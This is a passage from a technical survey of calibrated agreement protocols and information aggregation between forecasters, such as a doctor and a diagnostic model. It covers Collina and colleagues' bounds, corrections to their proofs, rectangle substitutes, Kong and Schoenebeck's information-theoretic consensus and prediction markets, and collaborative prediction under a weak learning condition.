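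Other methods keep the features in use throughout the conversation. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), Shi, Hussing and colleagues have each agent make a new raw forecast every round from its own observations and the previous message. They then correct the raw forecast with a function of that forecast and the previous message, which they fit to past conversations with known outcomes. Used in place of Converse, this method could give different replies for two patients about whom the doctor had said the same thing. However, its guarantee is narrower. Shi and colleagues prove that the correction recovers the ideal forecast in a particular family of problems, given enough data to learn the correction exactly, while Converse's calibration holds for any sequence of outcomes.

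Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Collaborative Prediction* that the earlier result does not address whether the parties combine their information. They strengthen conversation calibration by also requiring each party's forecasts to be at least as accurate as the best of a chosen set of predictors that use that party's own features.

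## Extensions to actions, many outcomes, several parties and single conversations

So far the doctor and the model have exchanged one probability about one illness. In practice a doctor weighs several diagnoses, must choose a treatment, may consult more than one adviser, and may face a question that will never come up again. Collina and colleagues extend their theorem to each of these situations. Each extension still uses a bounded potential that improves whenever the parties disagree, but the messages, the calibration condition and the bound change.

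### Several outcomes at once

Suppose the doctor and the model forecast d quantities for each patient, such as the probabilities of d illnesses. Each message is now a list of d numbers, and the conversation ends when two successive lists differ by less than epsilon in every entry.

Full calibration would treat each possible list of numbers as a separate forecast. With ten illnesses and ten possible values for each number, there are ten billion lists, far too many to check. Collina and colleagues instead require conversation calibration for each illness separately, regardless of what the two parties said about the others. The number of groups to check then grows only in proportion to d, the number of illnesses.

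The potential is now the squared error summed over all d forecasts, which can be as high as d instead of 1. The gain from each round of disagreement is the same as before, so the limit rises to about d/(delta × epsilon²) rounds.

A cruder argument, which Goel sketches in lecture slides, gives d²/(delta × epsilon²). Suppose there are five illnesses and the parties disagree about at least one of them on 10% of days. They may disagree about each illness on only 2% of days, so an argument that tracks one illness can guarantee only a fifth of the gain. Collina and colleagues avoid this second factor of d by adding the gains across all illnesses, so each day of disagreement contributes at least epsilon² to the total, whichever illness it concerns.

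Even the first factor of d disappears if exactly one of the d illnesses is present and the opening message is a probability distribution over them. The total squared error of such a message is at most 2, which occurs when the forecaster is certain of the wrong illness. The same proof then limits the number of rounds to about 2/(delta × epsilon²) for any d.

More outcomes still require more data, because the number of days in the proof grows with the cube of d. Separate calibration can also produce inconsistent probabilities, such as 50%, 40% and 30% for three mutually exclusive illnesses.

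### Naming a treatment instead of a number

Few doctors would want to state ten probabilities in every message, so in another version of the protocol each party names only the action it thinks best. Both parties know a utility function that gives every combination of action and outcome a value between 0 and 1. Each party privately forecasts the outcome and names the action with the highest expected utility under that forecast.

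For example, suppose a patient with a fever and stomach pain has a virus, a bacterial infection or appendicitis, and the doctor can choose among three treatments.

| Treatment | Utility if virus | Utility if bacterial infection | Utility if appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Antibiotics | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Surgery | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |

The model recommends rest. The doctor privately assigns the three illnesses probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10%, so she expects a utility of 0.60 from rest, 0.84 from antibiotics and 0.41 from surgery. She names antibiotics. For another patient, her probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. Antibiotics are still best at 0.80, but rest is close at 0.72.

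Collina and colleagues count the parties as agreeing if each judges, from its own latest forecast, that the other's action is at most epsilon worse than its own best action. With epsilon at 0.1, the doctor could accept rest for the second patient but not for the first.

The matching calibration condition is decision-conversation calibration. For each round, it groups the days by the action the other party just named and the action this party named in reply. Within each group, this party's average forecast must equal the average outcome in every coordinate. With three treatments, there are nine groups to check in each round.

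Suppose the two patients represent two equally common types, which together make up the group for whom the model recommends rest and the doctor then recommends antibiotics. Her average forecast for the group is 50% virus, 40% bacterial infection and 10% appendicitis. She meets the condition if these are the group's actual shares, even if her forecast for each type is wrong.

This is enough because a treatment's average utility depends only on how common each illness is in the group. Rest would have given these patients an average utility of 0.66, and antibiotics 0.82. The gain of 0.16 is the average of the 0.24 and 0.08 that the doctor expected. So if she is calibrated, her changes of treatment improve the results by as much as she expects.

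The utility of the named actions can therefore replace squared error as the potential. If, on more than a fraction delta of days, the speaker expects the action just offered to yield at least epsilon less utility than its own, the reply raises average utility by more than delta × epsilon. Since utility cannot exceed 1, this can happen in at most 1/(delta × epsilon) rounds after the first. With epsilon and delta both at 0.1, the limit is 101 messages, compared with 1,000 for a single probability.

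The limit does not depend on d because utility is a single number however many outcomes there are. It grows with 1/epsilon instead of 1/epsilon² because gaps in utility are counted directly, without the squaring applied to gaps between forecasts. But the two epsilons measure different things, and agreeing on a treatment is usually easier than agreeing on every probability.

Longer conversations again lead to higher utility. For example, if epsilon is 0.1 and at least a tenth of conversations reach round 21, average utility over all days rises by about 0.2.

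### Two problems in the proof

Collina and colleagues' theorem states a limit of 1/(2 × delta × epsilon) + 1. The proof supports only a weaker limit of 1/(delta × epsilon) + 1, because it counts for each round a gain that takes two rounds to achieve.

The other problem is the definition of agreement. The proof assumes that a conversation continues only if the speaker objects to the action it has just been offered. Under the definition, the conversation also continues if the other party alone objects, based on a forecast it made before hearing the reply.

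This can keep two perfectly calibrated parties talking forever. Suppose that three of four treatments would cure any given patient, and the parties name those three in rotation. If every set of three and every order is equally common, then whenever a party replies to one treatment with another, both always work, and each of the remaining two works half the time. A party that privately forecasts these chances is calibrated and has no objection to the treatment it was offered. But the other party last forecast only an even chance that the new treatment would work. The parties therefore never meet the definition, although every treatment they name would work.

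A small change repairs the proof. A party repeats the action just offered, ending the conversation, if that action is within epsilon of its own best. Otherwise it names its own best action. The calibration condition then applies to the actions as named, and a party continues the conversation only when it expects to gain more than epsilon. They end with an action that one party considers best and the other considers nearly best.

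### Learning to be calibrated about decisions

Almost-One-Step-Ahead forecasts one number at a time, so it cannot enforce this condition. Collina and colleagues instead use an algorithm from *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023). It takes a list of events and makes forecasts that are nearly right on average over the days when each event occurs. An event may depend on the conversation so far and on the forecast itself. For example, an event could be that the doctor has just said antibiotics and the forecast favours surgery.

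The algorithm keeps a weight for each combination of event, coordinate and direction of error, and raises the weight as errors in that direction accumulate. Each day it draws its forecast at random from a distribution chosen so that the weighted error should not grow appreciably, whatever the outcome. If an event occurs on N days, the total error on those days is of order √N, up to logarithmic factors. The running time is polynomial in the number of events and outcomes, and the guarantee holds with high probability even if an opponent chooses the outcomes.

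Collina and colleagues run one copy for each round after the first. As in Converse, the patient's features affect only the opening message. They prove that the number of days required is at most of order

L² × d³ × A⁵ / (epsilon² × delta²),

where A is the number of actions and L measures how strongly utility responds to the outcome. For three illnesses and three treatments, d³ × A⁵ is 6,561. For ten of each, it is 100 million. This is probably too pessimistic, because the proof allows every event an error of order √T, as if it occurred on all T days. With the sharper rate that Noarov and colleagues prove, d² × A² is enough apart from logarithmic factors, which is 81 for three illnesses and three treatments.

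The theorem assumes that the doctor's unspoken forecasts are right on average for every pair of actions, even though she never has to state a number. Nobody else can check those forecasts directly, but a hospital could use past outcomes and the utility function to check whether her changes of treatment helped on average.

### What the utility function has to be like

Both parties must use the same utility function. If the model's utility function differed from the doctor's, the model's replies could lower her utility while raising its own, and no single potential would always rise.

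Utility must also be linear in the outcome. This always holds when the outcome is one of d distinct possibilities, because expected utility is then a weighted average whatever values the doctor assigns. But if the outcome is blood pressure and a drug helps only patients above some threshold, two groups with the same average blood pressure can benefit very differently, so a forecast that is right on average can still lead to the wrong decision. One remedy is to divide blood pressure into ranges and treat each as a separate outcome, but this increases d and so the number of days.

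Naming only an action can also leave out information that would change the decision. Shi and colleagues give an example that resembles the coin chain. Three fair coins b₁, b₂ and b₃ each count as +1 or −1. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, Bob sees b₂, and the probability that action 1 is the right one of two actions is

1/2 + 0.20 × b₁ + 0.15 × b₁b₂ + 0.10 × b₁b₂b₃.

If b₁ is +1, Alice names action 1. Bob names action 1 too, whatever his coin shows, because 0.15 is less than 0.20. They agree, and Alice has learned nothing about b₂. Yet in a quarter of cases, when b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1, the three coins together favour the other action. If they had exchanged exact probabilities, they would have found this out by the third message.

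The loss here is small, since the chosen action is right 45% of the time in those cases and the better one would be right 55% of the time. The loss can be much larger in other problems. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a random number from 1 to 32, and the remainder when their sum is divided by 32 determines which of 32 actions is right. Each considers all 32 actions equally good, so they can agree at once on one that has only a 1/32 chance of being right, although ten bits would reveal both numbers. More generally, Bedaywi and colleagues prove that in some games c bits of communication are enough for the best decision, but parties who agree at once obtain a utility of only 2^(−c/2).

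### More than two parties

Suppose n specialists discuss each patient, each announcing one probability in a fixed order. One of them, who can be the model, acts as the chair. The discussion ends when everyone's probability is within epsilon/2 of the chair's, because any two members' probabilities are then within epsilon of each other.

The chair has to be calibrated with respect to each other member separately, and the other members only with respect to the chair. With nine other members and ten ranges for each member's messages, the chair has to be calibrated on 90 groups of forecasts. Calibration for every combination of messages would require a billion groups. Each of the chair's forecasts belongs to nine of the 90 groups, so separate copies of Almost-One-Step-Ahead might call for nine different forecasts, but Noarov and colleagues' algorithm can handle overlapping events.

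Collina and colleagues state that 2n/(delta × epsilon²) messages are enough on all but a delta share of days, which would mean that the number of times each member speaks does not depend on n. Their proof supports only a weaker limit. If the discussion continues on more than a delta share of days, some member is at least epsilon/2 away from the chair on each of those days, but it may be a different member each day. This guarantees only that one member is that far from the chair on at least a delta/n share of days. That member's forecasts have a lower average squared error than the chair's, by at least (delta/n) × (epsilon/2)². The chair's next forecasts are at least as accurate as that member's.

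So each full circuit of the table reduces the chair's average squared error by at least delta × epsilon²/(4n), and there are at most 4n/(delta × epsilon²) circuits. Each circuit takes n messages, so the total is at most 4n²/(delta × epsilon²) messages. For five specialists, with epsilon and delta at 0.1, the limit is 100,000 messages instead of the stated 10,000. Adding up the gains, as in the case of several illnesses, doesn't help. The specialists are all forecasting the same quantity, so the proof guarantees only that the chair does as well as the best of them.

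The corrected limit still grows more slowly than Aaronson's for a committee in which everyone talks only to the chair. His bound grows with the cube of the number of members if all pairs must agree at once. But calibration for a group requires a very long record, of order n⁶/(delta⁶ × epsilon¹²) days, apart from logarithmic factors. This is n⁶ times the square of the order for two parties.

### From many days to one conversation

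The results so far apply to a long series of cases, whereas Aaronson's theorem is about a single conversation. Collina and colleagues connect the two by imagining two Bayesians with a correct common prior who have the same kind of conversation on many days, each time about a new case drawn independently from the prior.

They first show that a Bayesian meets the calibration conditions however the other party behaves. Suppose that after reading the model's latest message, a Bayesian doctor estimates a 30% chance that the patient is ill. Under the prior, 30% of patients for whom she would have seen and heard exactly the same things are ill. We could therefore replace the true outcome with a new random draw, with a 30% chance of illness, without changing the probability of any possible record of the day. Each forecast is then the true probability of the outcome drawn just after it, so the differences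 between forecasts and outcomes behave like winnings from fair bets. Azuma's inequality, a standard bound on such sums, shows that their total over T days is unlikely to exceed order √T.

The same argument applies to each group of days in the calibration conditions. A Bayesian may never send the same probability twice, so for numerical forecasts the proof also sorts the doctor's own forecasts into ranges. This weakens the bound on her distance to calibration to order T^(3/4), but the error per day still approaches zero.

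The theorems for many days now apply, so at most a delta fraction of the imagined conversations are long. Since the prior is already correct, the two Bayesians learn nothing useful from earlier days. Every day's conversation therefore has the same probability of being long, and for the first day that probability is at most delta. The first conversation's length doesn't depend on whether others follow, so the bound holds even if the parties have only that one.

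Collina and colleagues obtain a limit of 3d/(delta × epsilon²) messages for d quantities and 3/(2 × delta × epsilon) + 1 messages for actions. The factor of 3 comes from setting aside two thirds of delta for the chance that one of the parties is poorly calibrated. Because the days are imaginary, we can make this chance as small as we like by adding more of them. The factor of 3 then disappears, and when d is 1 the limit is exactly Aaronson's 1/(delta × epsilon²).

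With the corrected count and the modified rule for ending the conversation, the same reasoning gives a bound of 1/(delta × epsilon) + 1 for actions. The published figure is slightly higher, so it remains valid under that rule.

| Single conversation between Bayesians, with epsilon and delta at 0.1 | Published limit on messages | Limit without the allowance for poor calibration |
|---|---|---|
| One probability | 3,000 | 1,000 |
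| Three probabilities | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| Best action, with any number of outcomes | 151 | 101 |

The result for actions is new even for ideal Bayesians. Naming one of three treatments takes two bits, so 101 messages contain about 200 bits, compared with the six million that Aaronson's two-bit protocol allows at the same tolerances. But the agreement is weaker, since the parties may choose the same treatment while holding very different views of what is wrong with the patient. They also have to work out what each named treatment reveals about the other's evidence, and the proof gives no efficient way to do this.

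## When Bayesian agreement uses all the information

Alice and Bob can agree exactly and still know far less than they could. If each privately tosses a fair coin and estimates the probability that the two faces differ, both always say 1/2, as in the earlier example with two random bits. Neither learns anything from the other's estimate, but both would know the answer if they shared how their coins landed. This is called the exclusive-or problem, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call such an outcome a false consensus because the agreement leaves useful information unshared.

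Frongillo and colleagues judge an agreement by how close each party's estimate is to the pooled estimate, which both would hold if they shared everything they knew. The pooled estimate may still be wrong, but nobody can do better with the same information. In the exclusive-or problem, each party's mean squared distance from the pooled estimate is 1/4, the same as for someone who has seen neither coin.

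### Substitutes and complements

Agreement fails to use all the information here because each coin is useless without the other. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) calls such pieces of information complements. Its example is a commuter who wants to predict rain. Temperature or dew point alone is little help, but rain is likely when the two are close together. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, because each is less useful to someone who already has the other.

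We can adapt a small example with substitutes from Neyman (2024), *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. A coin lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time, and the two cases are equally likely. Alice and Bob each see a different toss and estimate the probability that the coin favours heads. Each says 2/3 after seeing a head and 1/3 after seeing a tail. The pooled estimate is 4/5 after two heads, 1/5 after two tails and 1/2 after one of each.

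| | Exclusive-or | Two tosses of one coin |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error with neither observation | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| With one observation | 0.250 | 0.222 |
| With both | 0 | 0.200 |
| Gain from the first observation | 0 | 0.028 |
| Gain from the second | 0.250 | 0.022 |

If both see heads, Alice announces 2/3. Bob infers that she saw heads and moves to 4/5. After he announces his new estimate, Alice moves to 4/5 too. Their final estimate is higher than both initial estimates because each toss is separate evidence for the same conclusion.

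Both already had an estimate of 2/3 before they spoke, so equal estimates in one state don't guarantee accuracy, even when the signals are substitutes. But the tosses differ with probability 4/9, and the initial estimates are then 1/3 apart. Frongillo and colleagues' theorem therefore requires the gap to be small on average over all states.

### From agreement to accuracy

The exact form of their condition, rectangle substitutes, compares Bob with Charlie, the onlooker from the two-bit protocol. It requires that

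mean of (pooled estimate − Bob's)² ≤ mean of (Alice's estimate − Charlie's)².

The left side is the value of Alice's remaining information to Bob, and the right side is its value to Charlie. The inequality must hold for every set of observations Alice might still have, combined with every set Bob might still have. Each combination is a rectangle in the table of their possible observations.

It is not enough for the inequality to hold before anyone speaks. Suppose Alice and Bob see the same coin toss, and each also receives a private bit. After heads, the bits match 90% of the time, and after tails they differ 90% of the time. Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that their bits differ. Both say 0.1 after heads and 0.9 after tails, so they always agree, even though pooling their bits would always give a probability of 0 or 1.

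At the start, Alice's information would reduce Charlie's mean squared error by 0.16 and Bob's by only 0.09, as the condition requires. But most of the reduction for Charlie comes from the toss, which Bob has also seen. Once the toss is public, her bit would not reduce Charlie's error at all, but it would still reduce Bob's by 0.09.

Now let g be the mean squared gap between Alice's and Bob's estimates at the end of any conversation. Frongillo and colleagues prove that under rectangle substitutes, each party's mean squared distance from the pooled estimate is at most

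6 × g^(1/3).

The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into N intervals, each at most 2/N long. If the boundaries are placed at random, one rarely falls between two estimates that are close together. So for at least one placement, the probability that Alice's and Bob's estimates fall in different intervals is at most N × √g.

If Bob learned which interval contains Alice's estimate, his own estimate would change little on average, by at most 2N × √g in mean square, because he could nearly always have guessed the interval from his estimate. If Charlie also knew the interval, the rest of Alice's information would help him little, because her estimate is within 2/N of its average there. Under the substitutes condition, that information is worth no more to Bob than to Charlie, so it adds at most 4/N² to the mean-square change. Choosing N close to 1/g^(1/6) makes the total 6 × g^(1/3). In the exclusive-or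 problem, the substitutes condition fails, because Alice's coin is worthless to Charlie but gives Bob the answer.

The bound is weak unless the estimates are extremely close. The prior alone guarantees a mean squared distance of at most 1/4 from the pooled estimate, so the theorem helps only when the typical gap between the estimates is below about 0.0085. To guarantee a typical distance of 0.1 from the pooled estimate, the gap must be about 0.00007.

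Those figures cover every possible conversation, but the standard protocol does far better. Under this condition, both parties come close to the pooled estimate after each sends one rounded estimate, and they reach it if the estimates they send are exact.

Agreement also lasts under this condition. Further messages cannot increase either party's mean squared distance from the pooled estimate, so two parties who are both near it stay near each other. Small violations of the condition weaken the bound only slightly. If the inequality fails by at most s on average for every division of the table into rectangles, the bound rises by s. In the exclusive-or problem, s is 1/4, which makes the bound useless.

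### Other measures of error

Frongillo and colleagues' extension of Aaronson's bound covers a family of error measures called Bregman divergences. Each of these measures starts from a smooth function G whose graph curves upward. The divergence from y to x is

D(y, x) = G(y) − G(x) − (y − x) × G′(x),

which is the height of the graph at y above the line that touches it at x. If G(x) is x², this is squared distance. If G(x) is x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x), it is Kullback–Leibler divergence. For every measure in the family, the best single estimate of an uncertain quantity is its average, and a version of the Pythagorean identity holds.

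That identity again provides a potential, which is Charlie's expected error. Alice says "medium" if the divergence from her estimate to Charlie's is below half the tolerance t, and otherwise says "high" or "low". The parties agree within 24M(4M + t)/t² messages, where M is the difference between the highest and lowest values of G. For Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits, M is 1, so the bound at a tolerance of 0.01 is about 960,000 messages.

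This version of agreement is more lenient than the earlier example of two catastrophe forecasts suggests. It measures the average divergence from the two estimates to their midpoint, which is only 0.005 bits for forecasts of one in ten billion and one in a hundred. The two forecasts would therefore agree within a tolerance of 0.01, even though the divergence from the higher forecast to the lower one is 0.25 bits.

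The accuracy theorem also holds for nearly all natural divergences. For Kullback–Leibler divergence, the bound has order t^(1/3) × (log(1/t))^(2/3). But the substitutes condition must hold for the chosen divergence, and the choice can matter a great deal.

Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and two tests always detect it but independently give false positives 10% of the time. One positive result raises the probability of disease to 9%, and two raise it to 50%. The second test reduces expected squared error about five times as much as the first, so the tests are complements by that measure. They are substitutes when information is measured in bits, because the first test provides 0.033 bits and the second adds 0.028.

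### Information in bits

Kong and Schoenebeck independently obtained a similar result with a shorter proof. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is one bit for a yes-or-no question with even odds and zero when the answer is certain. The value of a piece of information is the average number of bits by which it reduces this uncertainty. During a conversation, the public information about the answer never decreases, and each announcement increases it by the value that announcement has for someone who has heard the earlier ones.

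Consensus here means that no party's private information, taken alone, would add more than t bits to what is already public. Until the parties reach consensus, each round, in which everyone speaks once, adds more than t/2 bits. A yes-or-no question involves at most one bit, so consensus takes at most 2/t rounds. In the exclusive-or problem, the parties are in consensus from the start, even though the two coins together would add a full bit.

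To rule this out, Kong and Schoenebeck require the parties' private information to be independent once we know the answer. The two tosses of a biased coin meet this condition, since learning one result changes the probability of the other only because both depend on the coin's bias.

The proof uses interaction information, which is how much Alice's information reveals about Bob's, minus how much it would reveal if the answer were known. This equals the value of Bob's information to an outsider minus its value to Alice. Under the independence condition, Alice's information reveals nothing about Bob's once the answer is known, so the interaction information cannot be negative, and Bob's information is worth no more to Alice than to the outsider. In the exclusive-or problem, the coins reveal nothing about each other on their own, but each determines the other once the answer is known. The interaction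 information is therefore −1 bit.

Messages preserve this kind of independence because each message depends only on the speaker's information and what others have already said. Once n parties reach consensus, their unshared information is therefore worth at most n × t bits in total. With five experts and t = 0.01, that is at most 0.05 bits.

This bound has no cube root because it compares each party with the public record, not with the other party. Neyman proves a counterpart for Bregman divergences: if the average of Alice's and Bob's expected divergences to Charlie's estimate is at most t, each is within 2t of the pooled estimate. Neyman also notes that Kong and Schoenebeck's independence condition implies rectangle substitutes for Kullback–Leibler divergence. The reverse is not true, because two forecasters who saw the same toss have nothing to pool and so satisfy rectangle substitutes,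 but their information is not independent.

### Traders who announce estimates

In a prediction market, people trade on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as a probability. In a design by Hanson, traders take turns setting the price. Once the outcome is known, the market pays each trader the logarithm of the probability their price gave that outcome, minus the logarithm of the probability the previous price gave it. If traders set the price to their honest estimates, they are running the standard protocol.

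Kong and Schoenebeck show that a trader's expected payment equals the number of bits the trade adds to the public information. In a market on the exclusive-or question, the two traders together know the answer, but the price stays at 1/2 because neither can expect to profit from moving it.

Traders may also hold information back. Suppose Alice can trade before Bob, after him, or both. With two tosses of the biased coin, she expects to earn 0.082 bits if she trades on her information at once and 0.073 if she waits for Bob to reveal his, so she should trade immediately. With the exclusive-or question, she earns nothing by going first but can earn one bit by waiting, provided Bob discloses his coin as well as his price.

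Chen and Waggoner prove that this pattern is general. Under a strict version of a condition they call strong substitutes, traders reveal their information at the first opportunity in every equilibrium. Under the corresponding condition for complements, traders always delay as long as possible. In their model, traders can reveal everything in one trade. Frongillo and colleagues leave open which markets would reward traders for following a protocol that leads to accurate estimates.

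*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) studies markets in which three traders' combined information is enough to answer the question being traded on. If it is common knowledge that the traders care only about the current trade, the price reveals the answer once all three have traded, but strategic traders may not reveal it.

### How demanding the condition is

Rectangle substitutes is a strong condition. Suppose two different sets of symptoms both lead a doctor to estimate a 30% chance of illness. The condition then requires both sets to give the same pooled estimate when combined with any data the diagnostic model might have. It fails if a scan would settle the diagnosis for one set of symptoms but not for the other.

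It also fails when the answer depends on the difference between two numbers that rise and fall together. Suppose Alice knows a company's revenue, Bob knows its costs, and they want to estimate its profit. If revenue and costs are normally distributed with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, either figure alone removes only 5% of the variance in profit, and adding the other removes the remaining 95%. Collina and colleagues later replaced the condition with a strictly weaker one that linear problems like this can meet.

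Changing the question or the scoring rule does not always help. Chen and Waggoner prove that, apart from trivial cases, no pieces of information are substitutes for every decision, and that some are not substitutes for any decision one could design. But Neyman shows that if we choose the prior and the values of the quantity at random, the rectangle substitutes condition holds with positive probability, however many observations each party might make. The proof does not show that this probability is large.

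Parties who violate the condition may still pool their information. In the coin game, Alice and Bob have complementary information but still reach the exact answer. Exact false consensus also depends on ties, where different observations lead to the same estimate. If both coins in the exclusive-or problem land heads 51% of the time, Alice says 0.49 when hers shows heads and 0.51 when it shows tails, so an exact announcement reveals her coin. But with a tolerance of 0.1, the two-bit protocol treats both estimates as "medium", and the parties again learn nothing.

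Alice and Bob could also look for a better conversation instead of relying on agreement. Suppose some conversation of c bits would lead them to good decisions. Bedaywi and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a conversation almost as good, whose length is exponential in c but independent of the number of possible observations. The algorithm sorts each party's observations into a limited number of classes, chosen so that short conversations work almost as well with the classes as with the full observations. Alice and Bob then announce only their classes.

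The assumption that c is small is weaker than rectangle substitutes, which already implies that a few bits are enough for a nearly optimal decision. However, the algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of possible observations, which doubles with every bit a party holds. If the parties hold many bits, the algorithm would take too long to plan their conversation in practice.

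## Combining what two learners know without sharing data

*Collaborative Prediction*, by Collina and colleagues, sets a standard that is easier to meet than the pooled estimate and needs no prior. The final forecasts must be about as accurate as the best rule in a chosen class, such as all linear formulas with limited weights. Rules in the class may use both parties' features, but each party sees only its own, so neither can apply such a rule alone. The parties exchange only forecasts. A hospital and a laboratory that may not share records could work this way, as could a model that reads scans and another that reads doctors' notes.

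Over T days, the final forecasts meet the standard if, for every rule h in the joint class,

sum of (final forecast − outcome)² ≤ sum of (h's forecast − outcome)² + a remainder,

where the remainder grows more slowly than T.

### A signal hidden by noise

Suppose the outcome is 1 or 0 with equal probability and produces a signal of +1 or −1, respectively. Bob's instrument shows the signal plus some interference, which is also +1 or −1 with equal probability. Alice sees only the interference. Together they could always predict the outcome correctly with the linear formula 1/2 + (Bob's number − Alice's number)/2.

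Alice's number alone says nothing about the outcome, so she opens with 1/2. Bob's best formula is 1/2 + (his number)/4.

| Alice's number | Bob's number | Outcome | Alice, round 1 | Bob, round 2 | Alice, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.125 and then to 0. When Bob says 1/2, Alice can tell that the interference has cancelled the signal, so the signal is the opposite of her own number.

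Alice could skip this last step, repeat Bob's prediction of 1/2, and still satisfy conversation calibration, because half of the outcomes on those days are 1. Collina and colleagues therefore add a condition that requires each party to use its own features in every round.

### Leaving no better rule unused

Each party has its own class of rules, which use only that party's features. Take the days on which Bob's last forecast was v′ and Alice replied with v. The new condition requires that, for every rule h in her class,

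sum of (v − outcome)² ≤ sum of (h's forecast − outcome)²,

with both sums over those days. Bob must meet the same condition in his rounds. If Alice repeated Bob's 1/2 in the example, the left side would average 0.25 a day, while the rule 1/2 − (her number)/2 would have no error at all.

Collina and colleagues call this having no conversation swap regret. Regret is how much better some rule would have done in hindsight, and "swap" means that the comparison may use a different rule for each forecast value. The classes include all constant forecasts, so the condition implies conversation calibration, but it is stricter. A doctor fails it if patients who wince at a touch are ill more often than she forecasts and her class includes a rule that takes wincing into account.

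Comparing accuracy over all days together would not be enough. Suppose the outcome is 1 only if Alice's and Bob's fair coins both land heads, and someone forecasts 1/2 when Alice's coin shows heads and 0 otherwise. The average squared error is 1/8, and no linear rule based on one coin does better overall. Yet a linear rule that uses both coins lowers the error to 1/16. Looking separately at the days with a forecast of 1/2 shows that the forecast can be improved, because Bob's coin determines the outcome on those days.

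### The weak learning condition

Whether these one-sided comparisons are enough depends on how the joint class relates to the two separate ones. Suppose some joint rule has an average squared error lower than the best constant forecast's by γ. Under the weak learning condition, some rule of Alice's or Bob's must then beat the best constant forecast by at least w(γ), where w is an increasing function that is positive whenever γ is. This one-sided gain may be far smaller than the joint gain, but the condition must hold for every distribution of cases, including the distribution within any group of days.

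Exclusive-or fails the condition. A joint rule that compares the two coins has no error, which improves on the constant 1/2 by 1/4, but no rule that uses only one coin improves on the constant at all. If the joint class contains only linear formulas, the condition holds, but the guarantee doesn't help here because the best linear formula also predicts 1/2 every time.

Linear rules with limited weights always satisfy the condition. More generally, Collina and colleagues prove it for joint rules that add a function of Alice's features to a function of Bob's. Each function must stay between −C and C for some C of at least 1/2, apart from an added constant, and the classes must also contain scaled-down versions of their functions. Then

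w(γ) = γ²/(16C²).

To see why, suppose a joint rule gains γ. Its covariance with the outcome must be at least γ/2. The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so either Alice's part or Bob's has a covariance of at least γ/4. Multiplying that part by γ/(4C²) and adding it to the best constant gives a one-sided rule that gains at least γ²/(16C²). The covariance of a product does not split this way, so the argument does not apply to exclusive-or.

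The square in this formula is unavoidable. In a version of this example by Collina and colleagues, the interference is ten times as strong as the signal, outcomes are +1 or −1, and no weight may exceed 1. The best joint rule then lowers the squared error by 0.0975, and the best one-sided rule lowers it by only 0.0099. With unlimited weights, the joint rule could subtract the interference and scale up what was left to forecast perfectly, while the one-sided gain would stay at 0.0099. Stronger interference could make that gain arbitrarily small, so the condition requires some limit on the weights.

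This condition is still much weaker than requiring the parties' information to be substitutes, which would imply it with w(γ) = γ/2. The earlier example of estimating a company's profit from its revenue and costs violates the substitutes condition, but either figure alone helps a little, and weak learning requires only a small gain.

### Why agreement rules out a much better joint rule

Suppose Alice and Bob have no conversation swap regret and make the same forecasts on the same days. Take all the days on which they forecast v. Because the forecasts are calibrated, v is the best constant for those days. If a joint rule did better than v on them, then by weak learning, Alice or Bob would also have a rule that did better. Neither has one, because they have no conversation swap regret, so no joint rule can do better than v. This holds for every v, so no joint rule can do better than their forecasts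 over all the days together.

With small errors, the argument gives a bound. If switching to one-sided rules could lower the average squared error by at most r, the best joint rule is better by at most

2 × w⁻¹(r),

where w⁻¹ is the inverse of w. For the sums described above, this equals 8C√r. With C = 1, getting within 0.08 of the best joint rule takes an r of 0.0001.

The proof requires agreement because a joint improvement may show up only in Alice's rules on some days and only in Bob's on others. There must therefore be a single sequence of forecasts that neither Alice's rules nor Bob's can improve.

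Weak learning is also necessary for this kind of proof. Collina and colleagues show that for any classes that fail the weak learning condition at every w, there are cases where a constant forecast satisfies both parties but a joint rule does better.

### The online protocol

In the earlier protocol, the conversation ended when two successive forecasts were close. This might happen in round 4 on one day and round 9 on the next, and a sequence of forecasts taken from different rounds may not meet the condition, even if the sequence from each individual round does. The new protocol therefore runs for exactly K rounds every day.

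As before, only a limited number of rounds can have large gaps between successive forecasts. Collina and colleagues prove that in some round the forecasts move by epsilon or more on at most a fraction 1/(2 × K × epsilon²) of days, plus a term for learning errors. With K = 1,000 and epsilon = 0.1, the bound is 5% of days plus the error term.

That round may come in the middle of the conversation, and the parties don't know in advance which one it will be. But they can still use the last forecast. Each party could always have repeated the message it had just received, so later rounds cannot make the forecasts much less accurate.

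To meet the condition, Alice runs a separate copy of a learning algorithm for each round and each range of Bob's last forecast. Each copy uses her features and past outcomes. She can start from any method whose forecasts become about as accurate as those of the best rule in her class. A known procedure then converts it into one that meets the stricter comparison for each forecast value. For linear rules, a fast starting method has a total excess error of at most about 185 over 10,000 days with ten features, or about 0.02 a day.

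The conversion yields an error bound that falls very slowly as the number of days, T, grows. For linear rules, with K set to T^(3/28), the bound on average excess error is of order T^(−1/56), apart from logarithms and a factor for the number of features. Ignoring those and all constants, guaranteeing an excess of 0.1 takes 10^56 days with a million messages a day. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the bound does not guarantee useful forecasts within any realistic period. Like the earlier bounds on days, it covers the worst sequence that an opponent could choose.

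### Training on a fixed sample

Collina and colleagues also give a simpler method for cases that come from a fixed but unknown distribution. Alice and Bob hold their own features for the same training cases, and both know the outcomes. They round all forecasts to multiples of 1/m. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Bob fits a model to his features and sends Alice its forecast for every training case.
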